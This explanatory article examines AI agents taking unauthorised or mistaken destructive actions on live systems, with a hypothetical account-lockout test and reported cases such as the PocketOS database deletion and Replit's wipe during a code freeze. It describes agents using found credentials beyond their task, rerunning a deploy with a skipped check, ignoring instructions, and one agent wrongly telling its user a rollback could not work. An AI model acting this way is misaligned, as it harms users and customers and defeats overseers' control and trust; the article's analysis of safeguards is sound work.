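# AI agents acting without permission on production systems: the risks and the safeguards

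## What counts as an AI agent acting on its own against a live system?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, for instance to run commands on a computer or send requests to other services. Programmers use agents to write code, repair failing tests, install updates and administer servers. Some of this work involves production systems, also called live systems, which real users or customers depend on, such as a shop's order database or the service that checks passwords when people log in. An agent takes a unilateral action when it chooses to do something that nobody with authority over the affected system approved. This can happen without an attacker, and while the agent is working on the task its user set.

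Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, complained that every talk at a conference held by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used the word "agent" dozens of times without a useful definition. Hannah Moran of Anthropic then defined agents as "models using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* also distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in some of them, whereas an agent directs its own steps. People can read a workflow's code to learn what it could do to a database, but they have no such script to read for an agent, because the model picks each command as it goes.

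### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles a text, the prompt, from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds to the prompt with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool call.

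The model therefore acts on the machine only through requests that other software executes. A person or a program can step in before a request is executed.

In a short session described in Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. The user's one-sentence request named none of those commands. Bigger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds before handing control back. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

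To act on another system, an agent usually needs a credential (a password, key or token) that the system accepts as proof of permission. Users often supply one without thinking, by starting the agent under their own account. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run any command its user could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, so it can normally use a cloud or database login stored on the user's laptop. Agents also find credentials themselves. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log and described in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Agents sometimes ask for access instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to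 request missing credentials or access.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and services an agent can reach, but it can cover less than users expect. Bolin notes that in Codex, the sandbox covers only the tool that runs shell commands. Other tools that the user has connected must enforce their own limits.

### The terms, in one company

Suppose a company runs a hotel-booking site. Its customer database is a production system, because if someone deletes a row, a guest may arrive to find no room. The software company PocketOS has lost live data to an agent. The booking company's developers also keep a copy of the database on a separate server, called a test environment, where they can try out changes without affecting guests. The copy is a test environment only to the extent that it is separate from the live site. If it sends messages through the live site's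 e-mail account, a test booking can still send an e-mail to a real guest.

The company keeps its code in a shared repository, divided into branches, which are parallel lines of work. A developer tells the agent to delete "old-checkout", a branch she created and no longer needs. Her instruction is an authorisation, meaning consent to this action on this target from someone entitled to give it. Its scope, the set of systems and actions it covers, is the deletion of that one branch. Credentials also have a scope, which is often much wider. The developer's token may let its holder delete every branch in the repository.

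The blast radius of an action is everything it would affect if it went wrong. For the "old-checkout" branch, this might be nothing, or it might be the whole booking site if some forgotten deployment software still builds the site from that branch.

An irreversible action is one that can't be undone, or can be undone only with great effort or expense. Deleting a customer database that has no backup is irreversible, but deleting a code branch often isn't, because a colleague may have a copy. Claude Code saves a copy of each local file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that these copies can't reverse actions on remote databases, deployments and other outside services.

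### Can it, may it, and is it safe?

It is easy to confuse whether an agent can take an action (access), whether it may take it (authorisation), and what will follow if it does (safety). Suppose an agent holds a developer's token that lets it delete every branch, but it has permission to delete only "old-checkout". If the live site still depends on that branch, deleting it is authorised but takes the site down. Deleting another branch whose changes are all already in the main code harms nobody, but no one consented to it. If the agent's token only permits reading, it can't delete any branch, even when the deletion is authorised and harmless.

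Computers enforce access rights but have little information about whether a command was requested or is safe. The repository's server compares a token with a list of rights, but it has no record of what the developer asked for, so a command's success is not evidence that anyone wanted it. Whether the command is safe depends on facts about the systems, such as which software builds from which branch, and these may not be clear from the token or the instruction.

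An incident in Australia shows why it matters who gives an agent permission. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the agent's user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, tied the incident to "specification gaming", where an agent meets the letter of an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. The agent evidently had access, but even its user's approval would hardly have been enough, because a customer has no authority over someone else's place in a queue.

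It is harder to tell how much an instruction authorises than the branch example suggests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic has it treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a question such as "Can we fix this?" authorises nothing. Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost all useful work, since the user who wanted failing tests fixed never named any commands. In practice, Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without review, and makes exceptions for routine steps such as installing packages the project already lists. It applies the rule strictly to deletions, credentials the agent happens to find, and shared systems.

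In general, it seems roughly right that an agent needs more explicit consent the further an action reaches and the harder it is to undo. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user plainly wanted a cleanup but may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the request was too vague to authorize deleting everyone else's.

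### Four causes

In March 2026 Anthropic listed four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager action serves the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorised. For example, an agent might use a credential it happened to find or delete something in its way. Anthropic says such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving that crosses a boundary.

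In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what it is acting on or how much its action will affect. For example, it might treat a shared database as a test copy, or a colleague's branch as its own.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or other text that the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

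Overeager actions and honest mistakes are the main subject here. Both can happen without an attacker or a hostile model, so a company can suffer them even when its defences against intruders work perfectly. Anthropic's incident log includes examples of both from its own testing. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database.

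Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. That label is debatable for the deleted branches, since an agent that misread its instruction may have believed it had permission. The same doubt applies to another of Anthropic's examples, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name. This was probably partly overstepping and partly a mistake about which job the user meant.

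It is still useful to distinguish using access without permission from mistaking a live system for a test copy, because the two need different safeguards. An agent that finds a stray access token can ask whether it may use it, and the answer settles whether it has permission. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy has no reason to ask, and if it does ask "Shall I clear the test data?", the user will say yes. Only a check on the database itself would reveal the error.

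### Why the same error can cost more

A single mistaken deletion does the same damage whether a careful employee or an agent issued it. The two cases differ in how many actions are taken before anyone checks them and how much the credential gives access to.

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, that rare errors compound over long sequences of actions. If each action goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n actions goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one error over 300 actions is about 26%.

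An agent's errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. The results of earlier steps stay in the prompt, so an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may act on that mistake in its next twenty commands. These results also often help the agent correct errors. When a test fails, the agent can see that its edit was wrong and try again. This works for code, but an agent that deletes data by mistake finds out only after the data is gone.

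Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping, last about 45 seconds or less. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they are watching, though an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion.

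Ordinary obstacles slow a careful employee down. If a password has expired, the employee has to ask a colleague, who may well ask what it is for. An agent processes the same error as another result in its loop and can respond by trying something else. In another example from Anthropic's log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

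An agent's access is also harder to limit than an employee's, because an employee's job changes slowly and an agent gets a new task every few minutes. The usual rule in computer security is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asks the public how to apply that rule when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that national cyber security agencies, including Britain's and New Zealand's, advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and say that agents should ideally do only low-risk tasks.

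It is uncertain how often agents take high-stakes actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by Anthropic's business customers and other outside developers, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls from the surrounding text, and Claude could not distinguish production work from tests.

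## How can testing an account lockout harm a live service?

An agent can harm a live system without deleting or changing any of its data. In a hypothetical case, the hotel-booking company asks an agent to check the security of its login service. The agent reads in the service's settings file that an account locks for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. It can't tell from the file whether the live service applies this rule, so it decides to test the rule by entering wrong passwords on production. To cover guests, staff and administrators, it takes 200 real usernames from the account database and tries five wrong passwords on each.

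The incident is invented, but companies do give agents this kind of work. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, began general sales of an agent that carries out penetration tests (AWS, 2026). In these tests, a tester attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses.

### How lockout works

Without a limit on failed logins, a program could try passwords on an account until one worked. Lockout stops this by refusing all logins to the account for a while, even with the correct password. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on securing web applications, describes three settings in its *Authentication Cheat Sheet*: how many failures trigger the lock (the threshold), the period within which they must occur, and how long the lock lasts. OWASP's *Testing for Weak Lock Out Mechanism* gives 5 to 10 failures as a typical threshold and suggests a lock of 5 to 30 minutes,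 so the booking company's settings are ordinary.

The lockout settings determine how fast an attacker can guess. Five failures per 30-minute lock allow about ten guesses an hour on each account. *Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014) calculates that Microsoft's earlier recommended settings for Windows, a threshold of 50 failures with a 15-minute lock, allowed up to 200 guesses an hour. Microsoft cut the recommended threshold to 5, then raised it to 10 after its support engineers saw many people lock themselves out by accident.

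NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government agencies, require a service to disable a password or other login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Waiting does not restore a disabled login method, so the user has to register it with the account again.

NIST also lists ways to slow an attacker down that are less likely to shut out the real user. The service can require proof that a human is logging in, or impose a wait that grows with each failure, for instance from 30 seconds to an hour. It can also run risk-based checks, which compare the login's location, timing and browser with the user's habits. OWASP describes a delay that starts at one second and doubles after each failure. Five failures would then block an account for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 =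 31 seconds, compared with half an hour under the booking company's rule.

A service can also limit the number of attempts from one internet address, which restricts the sender without locking the owner out of the account. An attacker can avoid this limit by using many addresses, so OWASP advises counting failures against the account. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, recommends considering both the address and the username.

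Commercial login services combine several of these methods. Microsoft Entra is an identity provider, a service that handles logins for other organisations. By default, it locks an account for one minute after ten failed logins (three for US government customers), and for longer if the failures continue. It counts failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, so a stranger's guesses are less likely to lock out the owner. Microsoft says it can't guarantee that a genuine user will never be locked out.

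### Two hundred accounts in fifty seconds

If a service counts failed logins against the account alone, anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out without knowing the password. This is a form of denial of service, which is making a system unavailable to the people entitled to use it. MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout* lists such lockouts as a standard attack and rates their likelihood as high. Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* warns that an attacker who has no privileges and has not logged in might lock every account in an organisation.

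The agent in the example sends the same requests as that attacker. If it tests n accounts with a threshold of k failures and a lock of d minutes, it sends n × k requests and removes n × d minutes of access. For the booking company:

- 200 accounts × 5 wrong passwords = 1,000 requests
- 1,000 requests at 20 a second = 50 seconds
- 200 accounts × 30 minutes = 6,000 user-minutes, or 100 hours of access

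On average, each request therefore takes six minutes of access away from a user, and each second of the test takes away two hours. The agent can send all 1,000 requests from one short script, in which case it sees the results only when the script ends.

Raising the threshold hardly helps. Margosis points out that an automated attack can lock large numbers of accounts very quickly whether the threshold is 5 or 50. With a threshold of 50, the agent would need 10,000 requests, which would take a little over eight minutes, and the 200 users would still lose 100 hours. At NIST's limit of 100 failures, it would need about 17 minutes, and all 200 would then have to register their passwords again.

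The 100 hours is the total time guests are locked out, which is more than the time they actually lose, because most won't try to log in during any given half hour. If one in ten does, the service turns 20 people away. The harm might also be smaller on a service like Entra, because the agent's attempts would probably count as coming from an unfamiliar location, and a guest at home might still get in. The agent would need to know which kind of lockout the company uses before relying on this.

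Locking one disposable account created for the test takes five requests and locks out no real user. The result is also more reliable, because a tester has to enter the correct password and see the service refuse it to prove that an account has locked, and the agent doesn't know the passwords of 200 real people. The agent may not be able to tell from the error message either, since OWASP advises services to give the same reply to a wrong password as to a locked account, so that attackers learn nothing from it. The agent might then see 1,000 identical refusals, conclude that lockout is broken, and try more passwords or more accounts to make sure.

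Entra stores the last three wrong passwords tried on an account and does not count repeats, so an agent that enters "wrong-password" ten times will not trigger a lock. The agent may mistake this for a fault and report a weakness that doesn't exist.

On a service that shows a message when it locks an account, the agent counts "Your account is temporarily locked" as a passed test. The message also means that a guest can't log in, but it is what the agent was testing for, so nothing in its results would prompt it to stop.

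### What happens after the lock

Some of the 200 accounts may be service accounts, which software uses to log in. For example, a nightly job might use one to send the day's bookings to the hotels. If the agent locks that account at 2:00 and the job runs at 2:10, the job fails. The lock expires at 2:30, but unless someone has set the job to try again, the hotels won't get the bookings until the following night.

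Retries can make a lock last longer. On Entra, if the first login after a lock expires also fails, the account locks again, and repeated locks grow longer. A guest who sees "invalid user ID or password" may assume that she has misremembered her password and try old ones. Phones and mail programs can also prolong a lock without anyone using them. Margosis notes that software with an outdated saved password may retry it many times in a short period. Windows doesn't count failures that use either of an account's last two passwords, though other systems may.

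The agent could also renew the locks by testing whether they expire after 30 minutes. Since it has no correct passwords, it might send one more wrong password to each account at minute 31. If the booking company's service follows Entra's rule, those 200 requests would lock all 200 accounts again, for at least another 100 hours in total.

All of this looks like an attack to the company's security staff. Elastic's *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected*, a ready-made rule for monitoring software, searches login records every 15 minutes and raises a high-severity alert when it finds many lockouts. Staff who receive the alert have no reason to suspect a colleague's agent. They might block the agent's address, which would do no harm, or force everyone affected to change their password, which would extend the disruption well past the original half hour. Responding to the alert also keeps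 them from looking at anything else.

The worst outcome is locking out the administrators who could unlock the other accounts. An Entra administrator can unlock an account early, but only if they can log in. OWASP advises that administrators have a way to recover their own accounts if they are locked out. A recovery method matters most where accounts stay locked until someone unlocks them manually, a setting that Margosis says can make a lockout attack crippling.

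ItBytes' *When AI Locks You Out* (2026) describes an agent that cut off an owner's access, though not through wrong passwords. While trying to repair a failed login, the agent made six changes in 15 minutes to the system that controls who can enter the company's AWS accounts. It never checked between changes that the existing access still worked. The owner lost access to all three accounts, and an attempt to reset the master password failed because of an e-mail delivery problem. The evidence is weak because ItBytes published the report itself and nobody else has confirmed it. The incident also doesn't show how often agents trigger lockouts by entering wrong passwords. It does illustrate why recovery should not depend on the system under repair, and one of the rules ItBytes adopted afterwards was to keep a recovery path that the AI cannot affect.

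### Four premises that leave something out

An agent could decide to test the lockout through reasoning that sounds sensible at each step. It might reason that this is only a test, that it deletes nothing, that lockouts expire, and that someone asked for security testing. A careful person in a hurry might accept all of these premises.

The login service locks an account at the fifth wrong password, regardless of who sent the passwords or why. Whether a lockout test is harmless therefore depends on which accounts it targets, and an agent that runs one on real people's accounts can lock those people out, even if it only meant to run a test.

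A lockout can harm guests even though it deletes nothing and the company could reverse it within minutes. A guest who could not log in before a free-cancellation deadline has paid for a room she didn't want, and unlocking her account afterwards does not refund her. An agent that checks only whether data survives will overlook the harm done when people can't use a service at the time they need it.

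Whether lockouts expire depends on the settings. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, a copy of a NIST security requirement, says that automatic locks are usually temporary because of the risk of denial of service. The requirement also lets an organisation keep an account locked until an administrator releases it. The agent in the example has read a settings file that sets lockouts to 30 minutes, but it is running the test because it doesn't know whether the live service follows that file, so it can't rely on the file to show that the test is safe.

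The request for security testing is the premise closest to an authorisation, but professional testers treat such a request as the start of a negotiation. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates the scope, which covers what to test, from the rules of engagement, which cover how to test it. NIST (2008) describes these rules as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before the test starts. The request "Check the security of the login service" specifies a system but not a method.

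The usual rules for security testing would prohibit what the agent did. Microsoft tells testers in its engineering playbook not to attempt denial of service. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the security-testing firm Praetorian, limits password spraying (trying a few common passwords across many accounts) to one attempt per account per hour. At that rate, the agent's 1,000 attempts would take about five hours, and on many services the failure count would reset between attempts, so no account would lock.

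The agent made an honest mistake about its blast radius and also went beyond what the user had authorised. Asking the user first would have exposed both errors, provided the agent stated the effect. Hardly anyone would agree to "May I lock 200 customers out for half an hour?", but a user could easily say yes to "May I confirm the lockout policy?" without realising that customers would be locked out.

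### What an authorised test would look like

Lockout testing is safest in a test environment. AWS advises customers to run its penetration-testing agent against non-production copies of the live system, because the agent's tools may change data or settings. The agent is instructed to use low-impact methods and has fixed limits on the load it creates, but AWS still warns of unintended effects on how an application works. In the lockout example, a limit on load isn't enough, because twenty requests a second is light traffic for a large website and the damage depends on whose accounts are targeted.

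A test copy can show that the lockout code works, but it leaves open whether the live service has the same settings, which is what the agent set out to learn. There is a good reason, then, to run a small test on production, as long as the right person agrees to it. OWASP says that the tester needs an account that they are "willing or can afford to lock". Suppose the manager responsible for the login service agrees that the agent may lock one new account, "lockout-test", on Tuesday between 10:00 and 11:00, and tells the security staff and the help desk. The agent then follows a shortened version of OWASP's procedure:

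1. Enter four different wrong passwords, then the correct one. The service should accept it, which shows that the lock doesn't trigger too early.
2. Enter five different wrong passwords, then the correct one. The service should now refuse it.
3. Enter the correct password 29 minutes after the lock began, when the service should refuse it, and again at 31 minutes, when it should accept it.

This takes 13 requests and tests the threshold and the duration. The agent could not have confirmed either one on the 200 real accounts. If the manager wants to know whether the rule also covers staff and administrators, the company can create a disposable account of each type.

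The agreement needs a stop condition because an unexpected result could lead an agent to keep testing. If the service accepts the correct password after five failures, the agent stops and reports that the lock did not trigger. It also stops if any other account locks or if people tell the help desk they can't log in.

Before the test begins, someone should also check that the lock can be undone. An administrator whose own account is not part of the test locks "lockout-test", unlocks it by hand, and checks that the correct password works again. Reading the unlocking instructions is a poor substitute, as the owner in the case ItBytes describes found when the reset e-mail failed.

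AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* is about testing agents, but much of its advice also applies to tests that agents run. It recommends writing down the test's scope and exclusions beforehand, giving the tester credentials made for the test, and checking the logs afterwards to confirm that the test stayed in scope. For the booking company, this means giving the agent one username and password and no access to the account database. An agent that has never seen the other 200 usernames is much less likely to test them, though only a technical limit on its access could prevent it from doing so.

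## What happened when agents damaged their own users' systems?

The lockout test was hypothetical, but agents have destroyed their users' real data. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

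### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane was using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing what he calls a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk storage that holds a database.

The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He didn't know that it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send instructions to the host. The agent sent one request containing the token, the volume's identifier and the operation "volumeDelete". Railway's server accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which Crane says took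 nine seconds.

The volume held the production data, and Railway's backups of it disappeared from Crane's account at the same time. The newest copy he could reach was three months old. Restoring it got his customers working again, but without the reservations and sign-ups made since then. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation e-mails. The payment company was still billing some of PocketOS's newest customers, although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

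On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway used "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site in case a data centre fails.

The agent's action was overeager, and probably an honest mistake as well, if the agent took the volume to be part of staging.

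### Where the accounts differ

Press reports disagree on several details, but Crane's own posts resolve most of them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* date the deletion to 24 April, while The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", so 24 April is correct.

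PocketOS was probably down for less than the reported 30 hours, though its data was incomplete for longer. The 30-hour figure appears in the OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and in many news stories. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already running on the old backup. Their recent records came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

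Accounts of the task also differ. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment, while Crane says the task was in staging. Both descriptions are defensible, since the agent was working on staging from a machine that held a token for production.

Reports also differ on how much data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months, which matches what Crane believed on Saturday. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". The later reports of a full recovery are better supported because Crane himself has confirmed the recovery, though it came too late to help the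 rental firms on Saturday.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether access to Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that the tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that a customer can limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. Crane's token had the widest scope, covering his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's sign-up steps made the widest token the easiest one to create.

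Abdelwahab's correction is fair, but a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane needed the token to manage web addresses, presumably including some for the live service. A token limited to the production environment would still have let the agent delete the production volume. Only a token limited to one kind of operation would have prevented that, and Abdelwahab lists something like that only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

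Crane and Abdelwahab disagree partly about what counts as a backup. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and concludes that these were only copies, exposed to the same failures as the original. Abdelwahab answers that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard and that separate disaster copies existed all along. For two days this made little difference to Crane, who could not see the copies and could not get anyone at Railway to confirm that they were usable.

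It is unclear why recovery took two days. Crane writes that he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes and quotes Cooper's startled reply, but later in the same post he complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. On Sunday, Crane praised Cooper for acting "the moment he found out". If the repair took only 30 minutes, most of the delay was probably spent reaching someone who knew how to start it.

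Nobody disputes how the deletion worked. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent through the API took effect immediately. Cooper called the API route a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point that had never received the delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

### Replit, July 2025

In an earlier case, an agent ignored an explicit instruction to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions and runs on the company's hosting platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program or its data, and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the application's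 live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin posted screenshots on X of his conversation with the agent, which wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute Lemkin's account. He called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases, so that an agent changing code would no longer be connected to live data. Masad also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin had tried to get roughly the same restriction by writing instructions to the agent in capital letters.

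The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt. The agent still had a working connection to the live database, and the database had no record of the freeze.

### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports from several developers in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted things they had not asked it to touch. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database after the agent chose to run "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together. Some begin by emptying the database so that each run starts from the same state, which is harmless when the database is a test copy.

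Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said they most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

On Mac and Linux computers, $HOME stands for the location of the user's personal folder, which normally holds their documents, settings and projects. A programmer who wants to run a test without disturbing her own settings can point $HOME at an empty folder first. An agent might do this in three commands:

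1. Set $HOME to a new folder, "/tmp/test".
2. Run the test.
3. Delete $HOME and everything in it.

If all three commands run in one session, the third deletes the temporary folder. If the third runs in a new session, the change made by the first no longer applies, and the same command deletes the user's own files. Sottiaux did not explain how the redefinition failed, so this is only one way it could have happened. Such an error is hard to spot because the text of the third command is identical in both cases.

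Confusion about $HOME fits Shumer's loss better than Lemos's. Deleting a home folder can destroy a database stored inside it, but Lemos described an agent that chose to run destructive tests. Sottiaux wrote only that the home-folder error was the most common pattern. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* strengthens this to "almost always", and Vaughan states that every reported deletion involved full access and no sandbox. Even if Vaughan is right, the reports can't show how much the sandbox reduced the risk, because nobody has published how many sessions ran with and without it.

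Sottiaux said such deletions were extremely rare and should not happen even with full access. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes his first list of remedies, which included changing the standing instructions that Codex gives the model and steering more users towards safer permission settings. He promised a detailed post-mortem within days. According to a news aggregator's summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI then told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and added training against destructive behaviour. The summary includes no figures on whether deletions became rarer.

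OpenAI had described similar behaviour before it released GPT-5.6, and the problem was not confined to that model. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student using the earlier GPT-5.4 reports asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. The student says about 700 gigabytes had gone by the time errors appeared for files elsewhere on the disk. Complaints have continued with newer models. On Codex's public bug tracker, a GPT-6 Sol user called lasertiger claims a loss of more than $10,000 in a report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. Nobody has confirmed either report.

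### Two deletions by Claude

Anthropic's models have made closely related mistakes. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked Claude for a script to stop agents leaving junk in his computer's temporary folder. The script would give each agent its own subfolder and empty it afterwards. Claude then tested whether the script would refuse to delete important places, including Guillemot's home folder. The script correctly identified the home folder as dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step reused the variable that still held the home folder's location and deleted the folder.

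Guillemot interrupted the deletion too late to save a week's work, though he later rebuilt most of it from code repositories and session logs. Tom's Hardware suggests that an automatic switch to an older model partway through the job, made for safety reasons, contributed to the error. This is a guess, since nobody reran the task with the newer model.

In the other case, the user had told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, work on the copies and leave the originals alone, according to 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, which draws on his Reddit post. Ten of the agent's eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test folder called "mirror", which contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. When the agent cleared out "mirror", it followed the junctions and emptied the folders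 that held the user's working files.

The agent deleted about 55,500 files, of which only 7,300 were meant to be deleted. Going by the time in the title of TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, it removed more than 500 files a second. The loss included the stored history of the user's code, so he could not use it to restore the rest. The agent told him straight away that it had broken something, but the files were already gone. Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to carry on after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help, though this one did not carry on.

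The user clearly told the agent to leave the originals alone, and the agent may have disobeyed by accident. He had asked for a separate test copy, but "mirror" was connected to the real files.

### The interruption at AWS

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. A service that customers use to examine their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon has disputed that the agent was to blame.

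Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the event affected only one service in one region. AWS nevertheless began requiring peer review for production access.

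The two accounts of what happened are compatible. Amazon accepts that Kiro was in use and that its permissions were too broad. Amazon is surely right that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. It is less clear how often an engineer would choose to when the job called for a smaller repair. If agents make that choice more often than people do, the agent contributed to the interruption, even though the permissions were also wrong. Amazon has published no figures that would settle this, and the newspaper's account relies on unnamed sources.

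### Which single change would have prevented the loss?

Founders tend to blame the agent and the host, and vendors tend to blame the access the customer granted. Crane called the PocketOS deletion a failure by Cursor and Railway. Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" that had been given a token with full permissions. One way to test these claims is to imagine changing one thing at a time and ask whether the data would have survived.

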